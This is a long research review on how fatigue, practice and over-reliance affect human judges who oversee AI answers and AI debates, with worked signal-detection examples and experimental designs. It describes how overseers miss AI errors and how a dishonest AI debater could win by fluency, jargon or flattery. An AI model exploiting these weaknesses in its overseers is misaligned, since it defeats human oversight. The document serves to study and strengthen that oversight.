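Anchor items work less well for debates than for tweets. An annotator can relabel 40 tweets in about six minutes, but rejudging 40 debate transcripts takes six hours, long enough for the judge to tire during the check itself. A judge is also much more likely to remember a debate she spent nine minutes on, and if she repeats her old verdict from memory, the anchors will make her look more consistent than she is. Giving the same transcripts to different judges in different weeks avoids the memory problem, but separating changes over time from differences between judges then requires a rating model and enough shared cases.

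## Do judges lean more on the AI as time passes?

Anchor items can show that a judge has become easier to convince, but not why. Suppose she reviews answers from a single AI and accepts more of them each week. She may have learned from its record that it is usually right (earned trust), or she may have stopped looking closely because nothing has gone wrong for a long time (complacency). She may also be tired and accept answers because that takes less work than finding fault with them.

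These causes should respond differently to a rest and to an obvious mistake by the AI.

| Cause of rising acceptance | After a night's rest | After an obvious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Stays high | Falls slightly, in line with the AI's whole record |
| Complacency | Stays high | Falls sharply, then climbs again as good answers resume |
| Saving effort | Returns to its earlier level | Falls briefly or not at all, because checking still feels costly |

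Earned trust should fall only slightly after one mistake. Suppose a judge has seen the AI get 50 out of 50 answers right. A simple way to estimate its reliability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 51/52, or about 98%. After one mistake, the estimate falls to 51/53, or about 96%. A judge who was relying on the record therefore has little reason to change how she works. If she suddenly starts rereading every quotation, she had probably been checking less than she thought she should.

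The predictions follow from the definitions, and nobody seems to have tested them together on people judging AI arguments. They can also be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, an obvious mistake might rouse a tired judge for a while, much as a telephone call roused Mackworth's clock-watchers.

### Why accuracy hides the change

In an invented example, a judge reviews single answers from an AI early and late in a long session. She can seem to improve while missing more errors.

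| Illustrative figures | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 70% | 52% |
| Right answers rejected | 15% | 7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (missed errors) | 30% | 48% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 82% | about 85% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.26 | 0.71 |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the late judge wrongly rejects 64 fewer right answers in every 1,000 answers than before and accepts 36 more wrong ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it goes up. With these figures, accuracy goes up whenever the AI is right more than about 69% of the time, and down when the AI is right less often than that.

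Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has barely moved. Nearly all of the change is in her criterion, and a higher criterion can be sensible. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln(share of answers that are right / share that are wrong) / d′

If the AI is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(4) / 1.56, or about 0.89. The judge moved closer to it, from 0.26 to 0.71, as we would expect of someone who had learned how reliable the AI is. But if, for the same AI, accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is 0, and she moved away from it. The best criterion is also 0 if the AI is right only half the time and the mistakes are equally bad.

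So whether she has become a better overseer depends on the goal of her oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework in which oversight can aim at error detection or, more ambitiously, at "synergy", where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. She now adds more to the AI's own 80% than she did at first, but she has become much worse at detecting errors.

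Accuracy is an even poorer measure of the judge when the AI is very reliable. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she scores 84% early and 91% late, and someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%.

### Measuring over-reliance

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, which in the example rises from 30% to 48%. Researchers have no single rule for when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests. Reliance may count as excessive if people

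- accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right,
- accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or
- accept wrong suggestions where they would have been right alone more often than they accept right suggestions where they would have been wrong.

The tests can give different results for the same person. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the judge in the example accepts 74% of its answers early in the session and 84% late, so she passes the first test early and fails it late. She easily passes the second test even late in the session, when she accepts 93% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Applying the third test would require knowing what she would have answered without the AI.

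*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to use people's unaided answers. The analysis keeps only the cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's, since someone who already agreed did not rely on the AI. It then counts how often the person switched to the AI's answer, separately for right and wrong advice. If a judge switched to wrong answers increasingly often over a session, but to right ones at the same rate, that would be good evidence of growing over-reliance.

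The drawback is that recording a first answer may change how the judge treats the AI's answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this step to keep people from anchoring on an AI's recommendation. A judge who has to answer first may therefore rely on the AI less than she would in ordinary work. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews have found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

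### When people can see the AI's record

People learn from an AI's record, at least when someone tells them what the record is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for, so that over the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

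In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. When the always-right advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong advisor, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and how often they accepted the advice did not change systematically over the conversations. In the fifth conversation, when students had been unsure about the question, the always-right advisor persuaded 90% of them and the always-wrong advisor persuaded 89%.

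The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. It also made the last conversation harder for the advisor. In that conversation, the advisor now argued against the answer the student had been most confident about, which was always correct.

| Students who gave up a correct answer | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
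| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. In the first row, students who had watched the advisor get four answers right were three times as likely to abandon a correct answer because of its advice as those who had watched it get four wrong. A judge can therefore have good reason to trust an AI and still miss more of its errors because of that trust.

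Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an advisor was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good advisor. Judges who get no feedback, like those in the main test by Khan and colleagues, might therefore accept a great deal at the start and continue at the same level. If they did accept more as a session went on, it would probably not be because the AI had earned their trust, since they would not have been shown how often it was right. They could still pick up hints about its accuracy. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, even students who got no feedback thought the always-right advisor had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, although this did not affect whom they followed in the last conversation.

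The conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute, which is much too short to show the effects of fatigue. Other studies of repeated advice were even shorter. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people received advice on only two trials, and its effect on their confidence showed little sign of carrying over to later trials.

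Acceptance of AI advice can also fall with exposure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received continuous AI advice became less willing to accept it, even when their own first answer was wrong and the advice would have helped. Some people may get tired of being advised. Acceptance fell less when the AI sometimes abstained, though the evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.055). The study is still a reason not to assume that everyone relies more on the AI over time.

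### After a long run without visible errors

The idea of complacency comes from research on people who supervise automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks draw their attention away from the automated one. They treat complacency as closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice instead of properly examining the evidence.

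This account fits some judges of AI better than others. Someone who approves a coding agent's steps while doing her own work has the divided attention it describes. A paid judge reading one transcript has no second task, so she may be less prone to this kind of complacency. But she still has to divide her attention between checking each quotation and following the argument, and she may neglect the quotations if they have always been accurate.

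In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied the problem with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid suggested a diagnosis, and participants could check it by opening the relevant readings before ordering a repair. In earlier experiments of this kind, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it fully, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip the checks.

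In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did. This fits the sharp fall in reliance that we would expect after an obvious mistake if people had been complacent. Their results also suggest that some people follow wrong advice because they don't gather all the evidence, some because they discount evidence that they see contradicts the aid, and some because they look at the evidence without taking it in. In a debate, a log of clicks might show that a judge never opened a quotation, but not that she read a damning sentence and failed to notice what it meant.

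*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) bears on how long renewed suspicion lasts. In the study, 36 people oversaw a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a hidden defect that the checks missed. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill.

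When the hidden defect came straight after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task the AI got right came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Participants seem to have become less suspicious after a single good answer.

This result is uncertain for several reasons. Only six people were in the group with the correct task in between, and they always met the hidden defect at the end of a round. Some tasks were also far harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants who met the hidden defect before the visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure only made people alert for a while, the six-person group's success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else must have lowered it, perhaps relief at seeing a correct result or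 chance in such a small group.

Participants improved over the session, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, mainly because they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. But they had also seen how their first three solutions fared, so practice, feedback and new suspicion may all have contributed. The study had too few tasks for a long run of successes to build up.

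Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the hidden defects. They were highly confident in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect unfixed and rated their confidence. In 65 of 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was only generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. Counting a judge's questions to an AI could similarly mislead a supervisor, since a judge can ask many questions that would never expose a wrong answer.

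Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and some described becoming complacent. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled that a made-up citation had made them start checking again. Interviews like these suggest what to look for, but people who have stopped paying attention may have trouble saying when they stopped.

The evidence from usage records is more mixed. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions and found that experienced users more often let its coding agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. If these users had only become complacent, we would expect fewer interruptions. They may have shifted their effort from routine approvals to the moments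 that seemed to need it, though these findings don't show how many errors they missed.

### Deferring to save effort

People may rely heavily on an AI without weighing its arguments. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who gave the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who gave a wrong one (5.6), and those who sent none did best. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, we might have expected the reverse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

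Harder questions probably led to longer conversations as well, so the pattern does not show that talking to the model did harm. It does show how easily deference can pass for oversight. Suppose that a judge knows the answers to a share k of some two-option questions and that the AI is right on a share a of all of them, whether she knows the answer or not. If she defers whenever she doesn't know, her accuracy is

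k + (1 − k) × a

With k at 40% and a at 75%, she scores 85%. She would score 70% alone, guessing when she didn't know the answer. She beats both her own unaided score and the AI's without assessing any arguments. She catches 40% of the AI's errors, but none on the questions she can't answer herself, which are the reason for having scalable oversight.

A tired judge could use this strategy more often, giving up sooner on questions she might have worked out. If k falls to 20%, her accuracy drops only from 85% to 80%, but she catches half as many errors as before. k should recover after a rest.

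Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents develop a similar "approval fatigue": they get so many requests for permission that they stop reading them. Their position paper proposes remedies but reports no new measurements. Its suggested warning signs include reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and overseers who disagree with the agent less and less. Both signs are ambiguous, because practice also makes reviews shorter and people should disagree less with an agent that has improved.

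Tiredness does not always make people defer. In an experiment with the same simulated life-support system, 32 engineering students worked once by day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they were much sleepier, but they checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully and were less likely to follow them blindly. They did worse on side tasks, apparently because they put the main task first. The students knew they were short of sleep, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid. A judge who tires gradually over an afternoon might not notice that she needs to compensate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tired judge trusts the AI more.

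Extra effort doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers spent several weeks answering 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final estimate.

Doing research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. They ended up correct 73% to 74% of the time, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Their comments help explain why. If they found nothing that contradicted the AI, they took this as a sign that it was right. One participant, struggling with a legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

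This growth in confidence happened within each question, so it is not evidence that people lean on the AI more as a session goes on. The team has released its data, which could provide such evidence because each participant did about 16 hours of research in total and saw the questions in random order. If the files preserve that order, someone could check whether people moved further towards the AI's wrong answers on their last questions than on their first.

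### Do two advocates protect the judge?

A debate judge cannot simply accept what the AI says, because it says opposite things. This removes the easiest form of deference, and it also makes laziness easier to detect. Suppose that a judge is right 84% of the time when she works properly, but in a fifth of cases she picks a side by some shortcut that has nothing to do with the truth. She gets half of those right, so her accuracy falls to

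0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 77%

If she reviewed single answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time and accepted a fifth of them unread, she would be right on 80% of those. Her overall accuracy would be about 83%, and few people would notice the difference.

In a debate, the shortcuts still open to a judge are mostly ways of choosing a side by its surface features. A tired judge might favor the more fluent advocate, the longer argument, the answer listed first or the side with more quotations marked as genuine. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Liu and colleagues showed that jargon, padding and fallacies sway judges even in a single short debate. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in conversations with one advisor. A debater who answers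 a judge's questions could also try flattery.

These shortcuts reduce accuracy if surface polish is unrelated to the truth, as in the calculation above. If the honest side usually writes better, they do less damage in testing but leave the judge unable to resist a dishonest side that writes fluently. In that case, a growing reliance on fluency would be as hard to see in her accuracy as a growing tendency to accept the AI's answers.

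A judge may also guess which side the AI would take if nobody had assigned it one. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". If she believes the AI is usually right, she can defer to what she thinks is its real opinion and give little weight to the opposing advocate. The risk is greatest when the debate is about an answer the AI has already given, as it often would be in real supervision. In most experiments, the judge has no such answer.

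There is little direct evidence on whether debate helps people who can also consult the AI. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard questions while chatting with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who also read one AI-written argument for each side scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. This is a weak form of debate, since neither side can answer the other. But when the researchers published, they knew of no test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who only heard a leading AI model argue for its own answer.

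## How can learning be told apart from fatigue?

Practice and tiredness both build up as a judge works, so a single accuracy curve can't show how much each has contributed. A simple model of one verdict makes the problem precise:

log-odds of a correct verdict = s − d + L × ln(1 + n) − F × m

The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the verdict is correct. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%. The other terms are

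- s, the judge's skill before any practice,
- d, the difficulty of the case,
- n, the number of cases she has judged so far, over all sessions,
- L, how quickly she learns,
- m, the number of minutes since her last break, and
- F, how much each of those minutes costs her.

Because of the logarithm, early practice adds more to her log-odds than later practice does. The first nine cases add 2.3L, and the next 90 add the same amount.

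In an unbroken session, the number of cases finished (n) and the minutes worked since the last break (m) rise together. At nine minutes a case, a judge who has finished 20 cases has also worked for 180 minutes, so nobody can see how she would perform with the same experience if she were rested. Rest relieves fatigue without erasing skill, so a break resets m to zero and leaves n at 20.

Two invented judges show how much a break can reveal.

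| | Learns fast, tires fast | Learns slowly, barely tires |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| F (per minute) | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Accuracy at the start | 73% | 73% |
| After 20 cases without a break | 78% | 78% |
| On the next case, after a full rest | 83% | 79% |

During the three hours of work, the two judges' accuracy never differs by more than two points. Statistical software could still estimate L and F separately from such data, because the model assumes that learning follows a logarithm and fatigue a straight line. But the estimates would depend on those assumptions, which nobody seems to have checked for people judging arguments. The rest period distinguishes the two judges whatever the exact shapes of the learning and fatigue curves.

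The model has no term for drift, though an experimenter could fit it separately to wrong arguments and right ones to see whether a judge had lost ability or changed her standard. It also assumes that a break clears fatigue completely. In Rosa and Colligan's (1988) *Long Workdays versus Restdays*, people did a simulated data-entry job for five 12-hour days, and their errors rose across the week as well as within each day. A night's rest may therefore leave some fatigue, at least after days that long.

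### Designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest useful design gives each judge the cases in random order, so that d averages out over the sequence, but the curve still mixes L with F. An experimenter could instead measure difficulty and adjust for it, but such measures can pick up fatigue. Räbiger and colleagues, for example, scored a tweet's difficulty partly by how much annotators disagreed about it and how long they took to label it. Tired annotators may disagree more and take longer, so adjusting for these scores could remove part of the fatigue effect.

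Comparing session starts with session ends is more informative, because judges begin each session rested. These invented figures are for judges who work three long sessions.

| Session | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Fall within session | Rebound by next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 76% | 71% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 3 | 80% | 73% | 7 points | – |

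Over the project, accuracy at the start of sessions rises from 70% to 80%. This ten-point gain is a better estimate of the effect of practice than the three-point rise from the first cases (70%) to the last (73%).

The falls within sessions understate fatigue, because the judges are still learning while they tire. Learning is fastest in the first session, so it hides the most fatigue there. If the judges' skill doesn't change overnight, the rebounds of eight and nine points are closer to the fatigue that had built up by the end of each session.

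Forgetting, warm-up and saved effort can all distort these comparisons. Judges who forget between sessions will start the next one with lower scores, which makes both the learning and the fatigue look smaller than they were. If judges need a case or two to get back into the task, their scores at the start of every session will be too low by a similar amount. That hardly affects the gain from one start to the next, but it makes the rebounds between sessions look smaller. Judges who know how many cases remain may save effort for the last few, so they may score better at the end of a session than in the middle, when they were already tired. An experimenter can drop the first case of each session as a warm-up, but should decide this before seeing the results.

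Randomly timed breaks give a cleaner estimate of F. Some judges will reach their twentieth case just after a break and others after three hours without one. These judges have the same n but different m, so the difference in their performance doesn't depend on the shape of the learning curve. Judges who can't predict the next break also have no reason to save effort for the stretch before it.

The main risk with this design is that a break may do more than relieve fatigue. It may rouse a bored judge, as Mackworth's telephone message did, or give her time to think about how the last advocate misled her. Giving some judges a few minutes of paperwork instead of a rest would show how much of the improvement comes from the interruption alone.

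To find out how much long sessions lower judges' scores, an experimenter has to randomly assign judges to long or short sessions and give everyone the same total number of cases. Suppose the short-session judges score 81% at the final case count, where the long-session judges in the table score 73%. Long sessions then lower scores by eight percentage points at that stage. Random assignment makes the groups similar in starting skill, and the equal totals give them the same amount of practice, so the gap should come from the schedule.

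Fatigue may not be the only cause of the gap, because short sessions take more days. If one group works nine short sessions on consecutive days and the other works three long ones, the short-session judges have more time to forget and more nights of sleep. Scheduling the long sessions on the first, fifth and ninth days would let both groups start and finish on the same days.

Tired judges who drop out are a greater danger. Suppose half the long-session judges finish with scores of 81% and half with 65%, for an average of 73%. If half of the weaker judges quit before the end, the average of those who remain is about 76%, and the drop in scores from long sessions seems to be five points instead of eight. Selection can also look like learning. Khan and colleagues removed nine of their 30 judges before the main test, so comparing the full group's early scores with the remaining judges' later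 ones could make the removal of weaker judges look like improvement. Comparing each judge's later scores with her own earlier ones avoids that mistake. In a randomized trial, the experimenter can address dropout by paying people to finish and reporting how many in each group did not.

The strongest design also tests both groups after a night's rest, using the same kind of cases and sessions of equal length. Any gap that remains should reflect a difference in lasting skill. If both groups in the example scored 82%, the eight-point gap would have been temporary, and long sessions would not have harmed learning. If the long-session judges scored 77% and the short-session judges 82%, about five of the eight points would be skill that the long-session judges had failed to gain or keep. More rest would be enough in the first case, but the judges would also need more practice in the second.

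If one night is too short to clear the fatigue, the common test can make a temporary loss look permanent. A second test after two or three days off would help check for this. It should be short, or the judges will tire again while taking it.

### Does rest remove fatigue and leave learning?

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that repeating an action builds up a resistance to repeating it, and that this resistance fades with rest. He called it reactive inhibition. Researchers now use the term mostly for the slowing of a movement that people perform continuously, so it is narrower than fatigue as defined here.

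Experiments on tracking a moving target show the pattern. In *Recovery from decrement as a function of successive alternations*, three groups did 15 four-minute trials with rests of 15 seconds, one minute or eight minutes between trials. Performance generally fell during each trial and recovered during each rest. Scores still rose from 20% to 80% over the hour of practice, and rose more in the groups with longer rests. A plot of such results over time is a rising sawtooth, much like the three sessions in the example.

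Those results alone do not show whether people with longer rests had learned more or were only less tired. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes learning from performance, which is what an observer sees during practice and can rise and fall for temporary reasons. It describes a 1954 study by Adams and Reynolds in which Air Force trainees tracked a target on a revolving wheel. Fatigue reduced or stopped their improvement during practice, but a later test, taken once the fatigue had passed, showed that they had kept learning. In a 1969 study by Stelmach, people learning to climb a ladder with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group, but caught up on a delayed test.

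These tasks are physical, and tired muscles recover differently from tired attention. The closest mental example comes from the addition task by Steinborn and colleagues. Response times became more uneven during the first session, with the standard deviation rising from 46% to 50% of the average. A week later it was back to 46%, and it rose to 52% by the end of that session. The average response time fell from 1,195 milliseconds at the end of the first session to 1,073 at the start of the second, so people kept their gains in speed and added to them. In the model's terms, unevenness followed m and speed mostly followed n.

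Rest may not remove every effect of long work. Hull's theory also included a lasting inhibition, a habit of not responding that people learn while tired. A judge could similarly get into the habit of skimming the second half of each transcript. She would still skim after a night's sleep, and the common test would correctly classify this as a lasting harm from her schedule.

### Do people also learn during the rest itself?

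In the sums task, people were faster at the start of the second session than at the end of the first. Either they had been tired and recovered, or they had improved while away from the task. Researchers have been arguing about the same question in a much simpler setting.

In one motor-learning task, people type a short sequence of keys, usually 4-1-3-2-4, with their weaker hand as many times as they can in ten seconds, then rest for ten seconds and start again. They often type the first sequence after a rest faster than the last one before it. Some researchers believe the brain replays the sequence during the rest and that nearly all early learning happens then. Others think people learn while they type, and that the rest only lets reactive inhibition, a fatigue-like slowing, fade so that the learning shows.

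Gupta and Rickard (2022), in *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements*, tested the second idea with 159 people. Everyone typed for six minutes in total, in bursts of 10 or 30 seconds with breaks of 10 or 30 seconds, and then did sums for five minutes. People with 30-second bursts and 10-second breaks sped up the most after the sums. Those with 10-second bursts and 30-second breaks did not speed up significantly, as expected if their breaks had already cleared the inhibition. Gupta and Rickard acknowledge that a learning theory can also fit these results if it assumes that the breaks between bursts use up gains that would otherwise come later.

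A more direct test is whether people learn less without breaks. Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, had one group type for 30 seconds without stopping, while another typed for three ten-second periods with rests in between. The group with breaks did better during training. But both groups then stopped for a three-second countdown and took the same test, and their scores did not differ significantly. The result held for 85 people in the laboratory and 358 online, and in tests after five minutes of rest.

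Das and colleagues also gave some people sequences that never repeated, so they had no particular sequence to learn. These people improved across rests about as much as people who typed one sequence over and over. The gains shrank when people could not see several upcoming keys and plan ahead, which suggests that planning the first few keypresses explains some of the improvement.

Other researchers dispute the fatigue explanation. In *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds*, 181 people typed for only five seconds at a time. They should have had less fatigue to recover from than people who typed for ten seconds, but their early performance closely resembled that of the ten-second group. *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning* reports that the gains also persist when typing periods end at random moments, which counts against the idea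 that people simply slow down when they expect a period to end.

Kistler, Fakhreddine and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the same view in *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning*. They filmed the hands of 20 people as they typed. The way the fingers moved together changed more across rests than during typing. Once people had learned to combine four keypresses into one smooth movement, they kept using it until the end of the session and used it about as often the next day. If fatigue had been suppressing it, they should have used it more after a night's sleep.

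That is good evidence that fatigue did not disrupt these movements. It is weaker evidence that people learned during the rests, because everyone had the same breaks. Das and colleagues included a group without breaks and found that breaks had no lasting benefit, though only for the first few minutes of practice. For rests of a few seconds, recovery and planning seem a better explanation than learning. The dispute continues, and *Neural substrates related to memory consolidation of learning multiple motor sequences* looks for brain activity related to memory strengthening during wakeful rest.

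*Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects* (Gupta and Rickard, 2026) is the best model for an experiment on judges because it tests both groups under the same conditions. In the first of two experiments, people in two groups each typed 175 correct sequences. One group did them in 35 short bursts with 30-second breaks, and the other in seven long bursts with 10-second breaks. After 15 minutes of sums, everyone took the same test in short bursts. The second experiment repeated the comparison with a longer sequence.

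| Advantage in speed of the group with more breaks (in standard deviations) | End of training | Common test |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Second experiment | 0.68 | 0.15 |

The group with more breaks had a large advantage at the end of training, but about three-quarters of it disappeared after the rest. Judging only by the end of training would therefore have overstated how much frequent breaks helped people learn. The remaining advantage could be due to chance or to a small real difference in learning. This group also made more errors on the test, so its members may have been a little faster because they were less careful.

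Tapping keys for ten seconds is very different from reading arguments for three hours, so the size of these effects and the time they take to fade probably don't carry over to judging. The dispute still affects how to interpret an overnight rebound. If judges gain skill between sessions, part of the eight- and nine-point rebounds in the example comes from learning, and the effect of fatigue is smaller than the rebounds suggest.

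Rest between periods of study reliably helps people remember facts, whatever its effect on learning finger movements. Soderstrom and Bjork also describe a study in which British postal workers learned to type postcodes more effectively when they spread their practice over more days. Judges who work in short sessions may likewise remember advocates' tricks better. If they then did better than long-session judges on a common test, that would be a real benefit of the schedule, but it would not prove that the long-session judges had been tired.

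### When speed and accuracy change in opposite directions

Learning and fatigue can affect different measures, so an experimenter who records only one measure may miss one of the two effects. In *Effects of prolonged work on data entry speed and accuracy* (Healy, Kole and colleagues, 2004), people typed numbers into a computer for a long period, divided into ten blocks. *Building predictive human performance models of skill acquisition* (Fu, Gonzalez and colleagues), which shares three authors with that paper, reports that people typed faster as the session went on, a sign of learning, but also made more errors, a sign of fatigue. Most of the errors were wrong or extra digits, and these rose sharply.

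Fu and colleagues reproduced both trends in a computer simulation of the task. To type a four-digit number, a person has to read the digits, remember where the keys are and press them. In the simulation, practice merges some of these steps into one, which saves time. Fatigue adds noise to memory, so the wrong key location sometimes comes to mind. The simulation matched the human results closely, with an R² of 0.96 for time and 0.91 for errors.

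A close match does not prove that fatigue caused the errors. People may have typed too fast to be accurate, and Fu and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors* similarly reports that after extended practice on demanding tasks, people responded faster and more often pressed a key when they should have held back.

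Boredom may also have contributed. Healy, Kole and Bourne (2014), in *Training principles to advance expertise*, describe a version in which people alternated between the plus and minus keys to finish each number, instead of pressing the same key every time. This small extra demand eliminated the usual rise in errors, which fits boredom better than resource depletion. In the model, F depends on the kind of work as well as its length, so a value measured with one kind of debate may not apply to another.

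The trade-off can also change during a day. In *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, office workers used the backspace key more as the morning went on, but their speed stayed about the same, so measuring only speed that morning would have missed the change. In the afternoon they became slower as well.

Experiments on judges should therefore record the time spent on each case as well as the verdict. Annotators speed up with practice, so a faster judge is not necessarily tired. If she also becomes less accurate, imposing a minimum reading time on a random selection of cases can help show whether haste is the reason. If her errors late in the session disappear in those cases, haste was probably responsible. If they persist, she was taking in less even though she read for long enough. This test is better than adjusting her accuracy for the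 time she took, because if tiredness makes her hurry, the adjustment leaves out part of the harm that tiredness does.

### How many judgements does an experiment need?

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% in one group of verdicts to 75% in another. If every verdict is independent, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

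The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. The terms in the second bracket measure how much single verdicts vary by chance.

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed to detect it. In the three-session example, detecting the eight-point gap between schedules takes about 430 verdicts per group, while detecting the two-point fall in the first session takes about 8,400 at each end of the session. A moderately large experiment could therefore show that long sessions do harm and still find no significant decline within the first session.

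Verdicts from the same judge are not independent, because good judges tend to be right more often than poor ones. If each judge gives k verdicts and their results correlate at r, the experimenter has to multiply the total by

1 + (k − 1) × r

With 50 verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 3,760 verdicts instead of 1,090, which takes roughly 75 judges. Even a correlation this small means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

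The two groups together would need about 1,130 hours at nine minutes a verdict. Wages would come to about $39,500 at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid.

The experimenter still needs at least 1,090 × 0.05, or about 55, judges per group no matter how many cases each person judges, because extra verdicts from the same people don't show how other judges would do. Under these assumptions, an experiment that split 21 judges between long and short sessions could not reliably detect a five-point difference, even if it ran for years.

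Comparing each judge's fresh and tired scores takes far fewer people than comparing separate groups of fresh and tired judges. A strong judge might score 90% when fresh and 85% when tired, and a weak one 70% and 65%. Subtracting each judge's tired score from her fresh one removes the 20-point difference between them, leaving only the five-point fall and the chance variation in single verdicts. If all judges lost the same amount, about 21 of them, each giving 50 fresh and 50 tired verdicts, would be enough. That is about 2,100 verdicts, compared with more than 7,500 when different judges work under each condition.

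In practice some judges will tire more than others. If their individual losses have a standard deviation of five points, the experiment needs about 29 judges instead of 21, still far fewer than 150.

The saving applies only if the fresh and tired verdicts come from equally experienced judges. In an ordinary session the tired verdicts come later, so learning hides some of the fall. Randomly timed breaks solve this by scattering each judge's fresh and tired verdicts throughout her sequence of cases.

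Comparing whole schedules is harder when each judge works both. A judge who switches to short sessions after two weeks of long ones keeps the skill she has gained, and may also keep habits she formed while tired. Having half the judges start with each schedule balances the ordinary gains from practice, but it doesn't help if long sessions have a lasting effect that short ones don't. Measuring that effect requires a separate group for each schedule, and therefore more judges.

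## How long should sessions be, and how should judges be checked?

Breaks reliably make people more comfortable, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain, and apparently nobody has tested them on people judging AI arguments. A schedule for a judging study therefore has to rest partly on evidence from other kinds of work, partly on a pilot and partly on convention.

### Do breaks help accuracy or only comfort?

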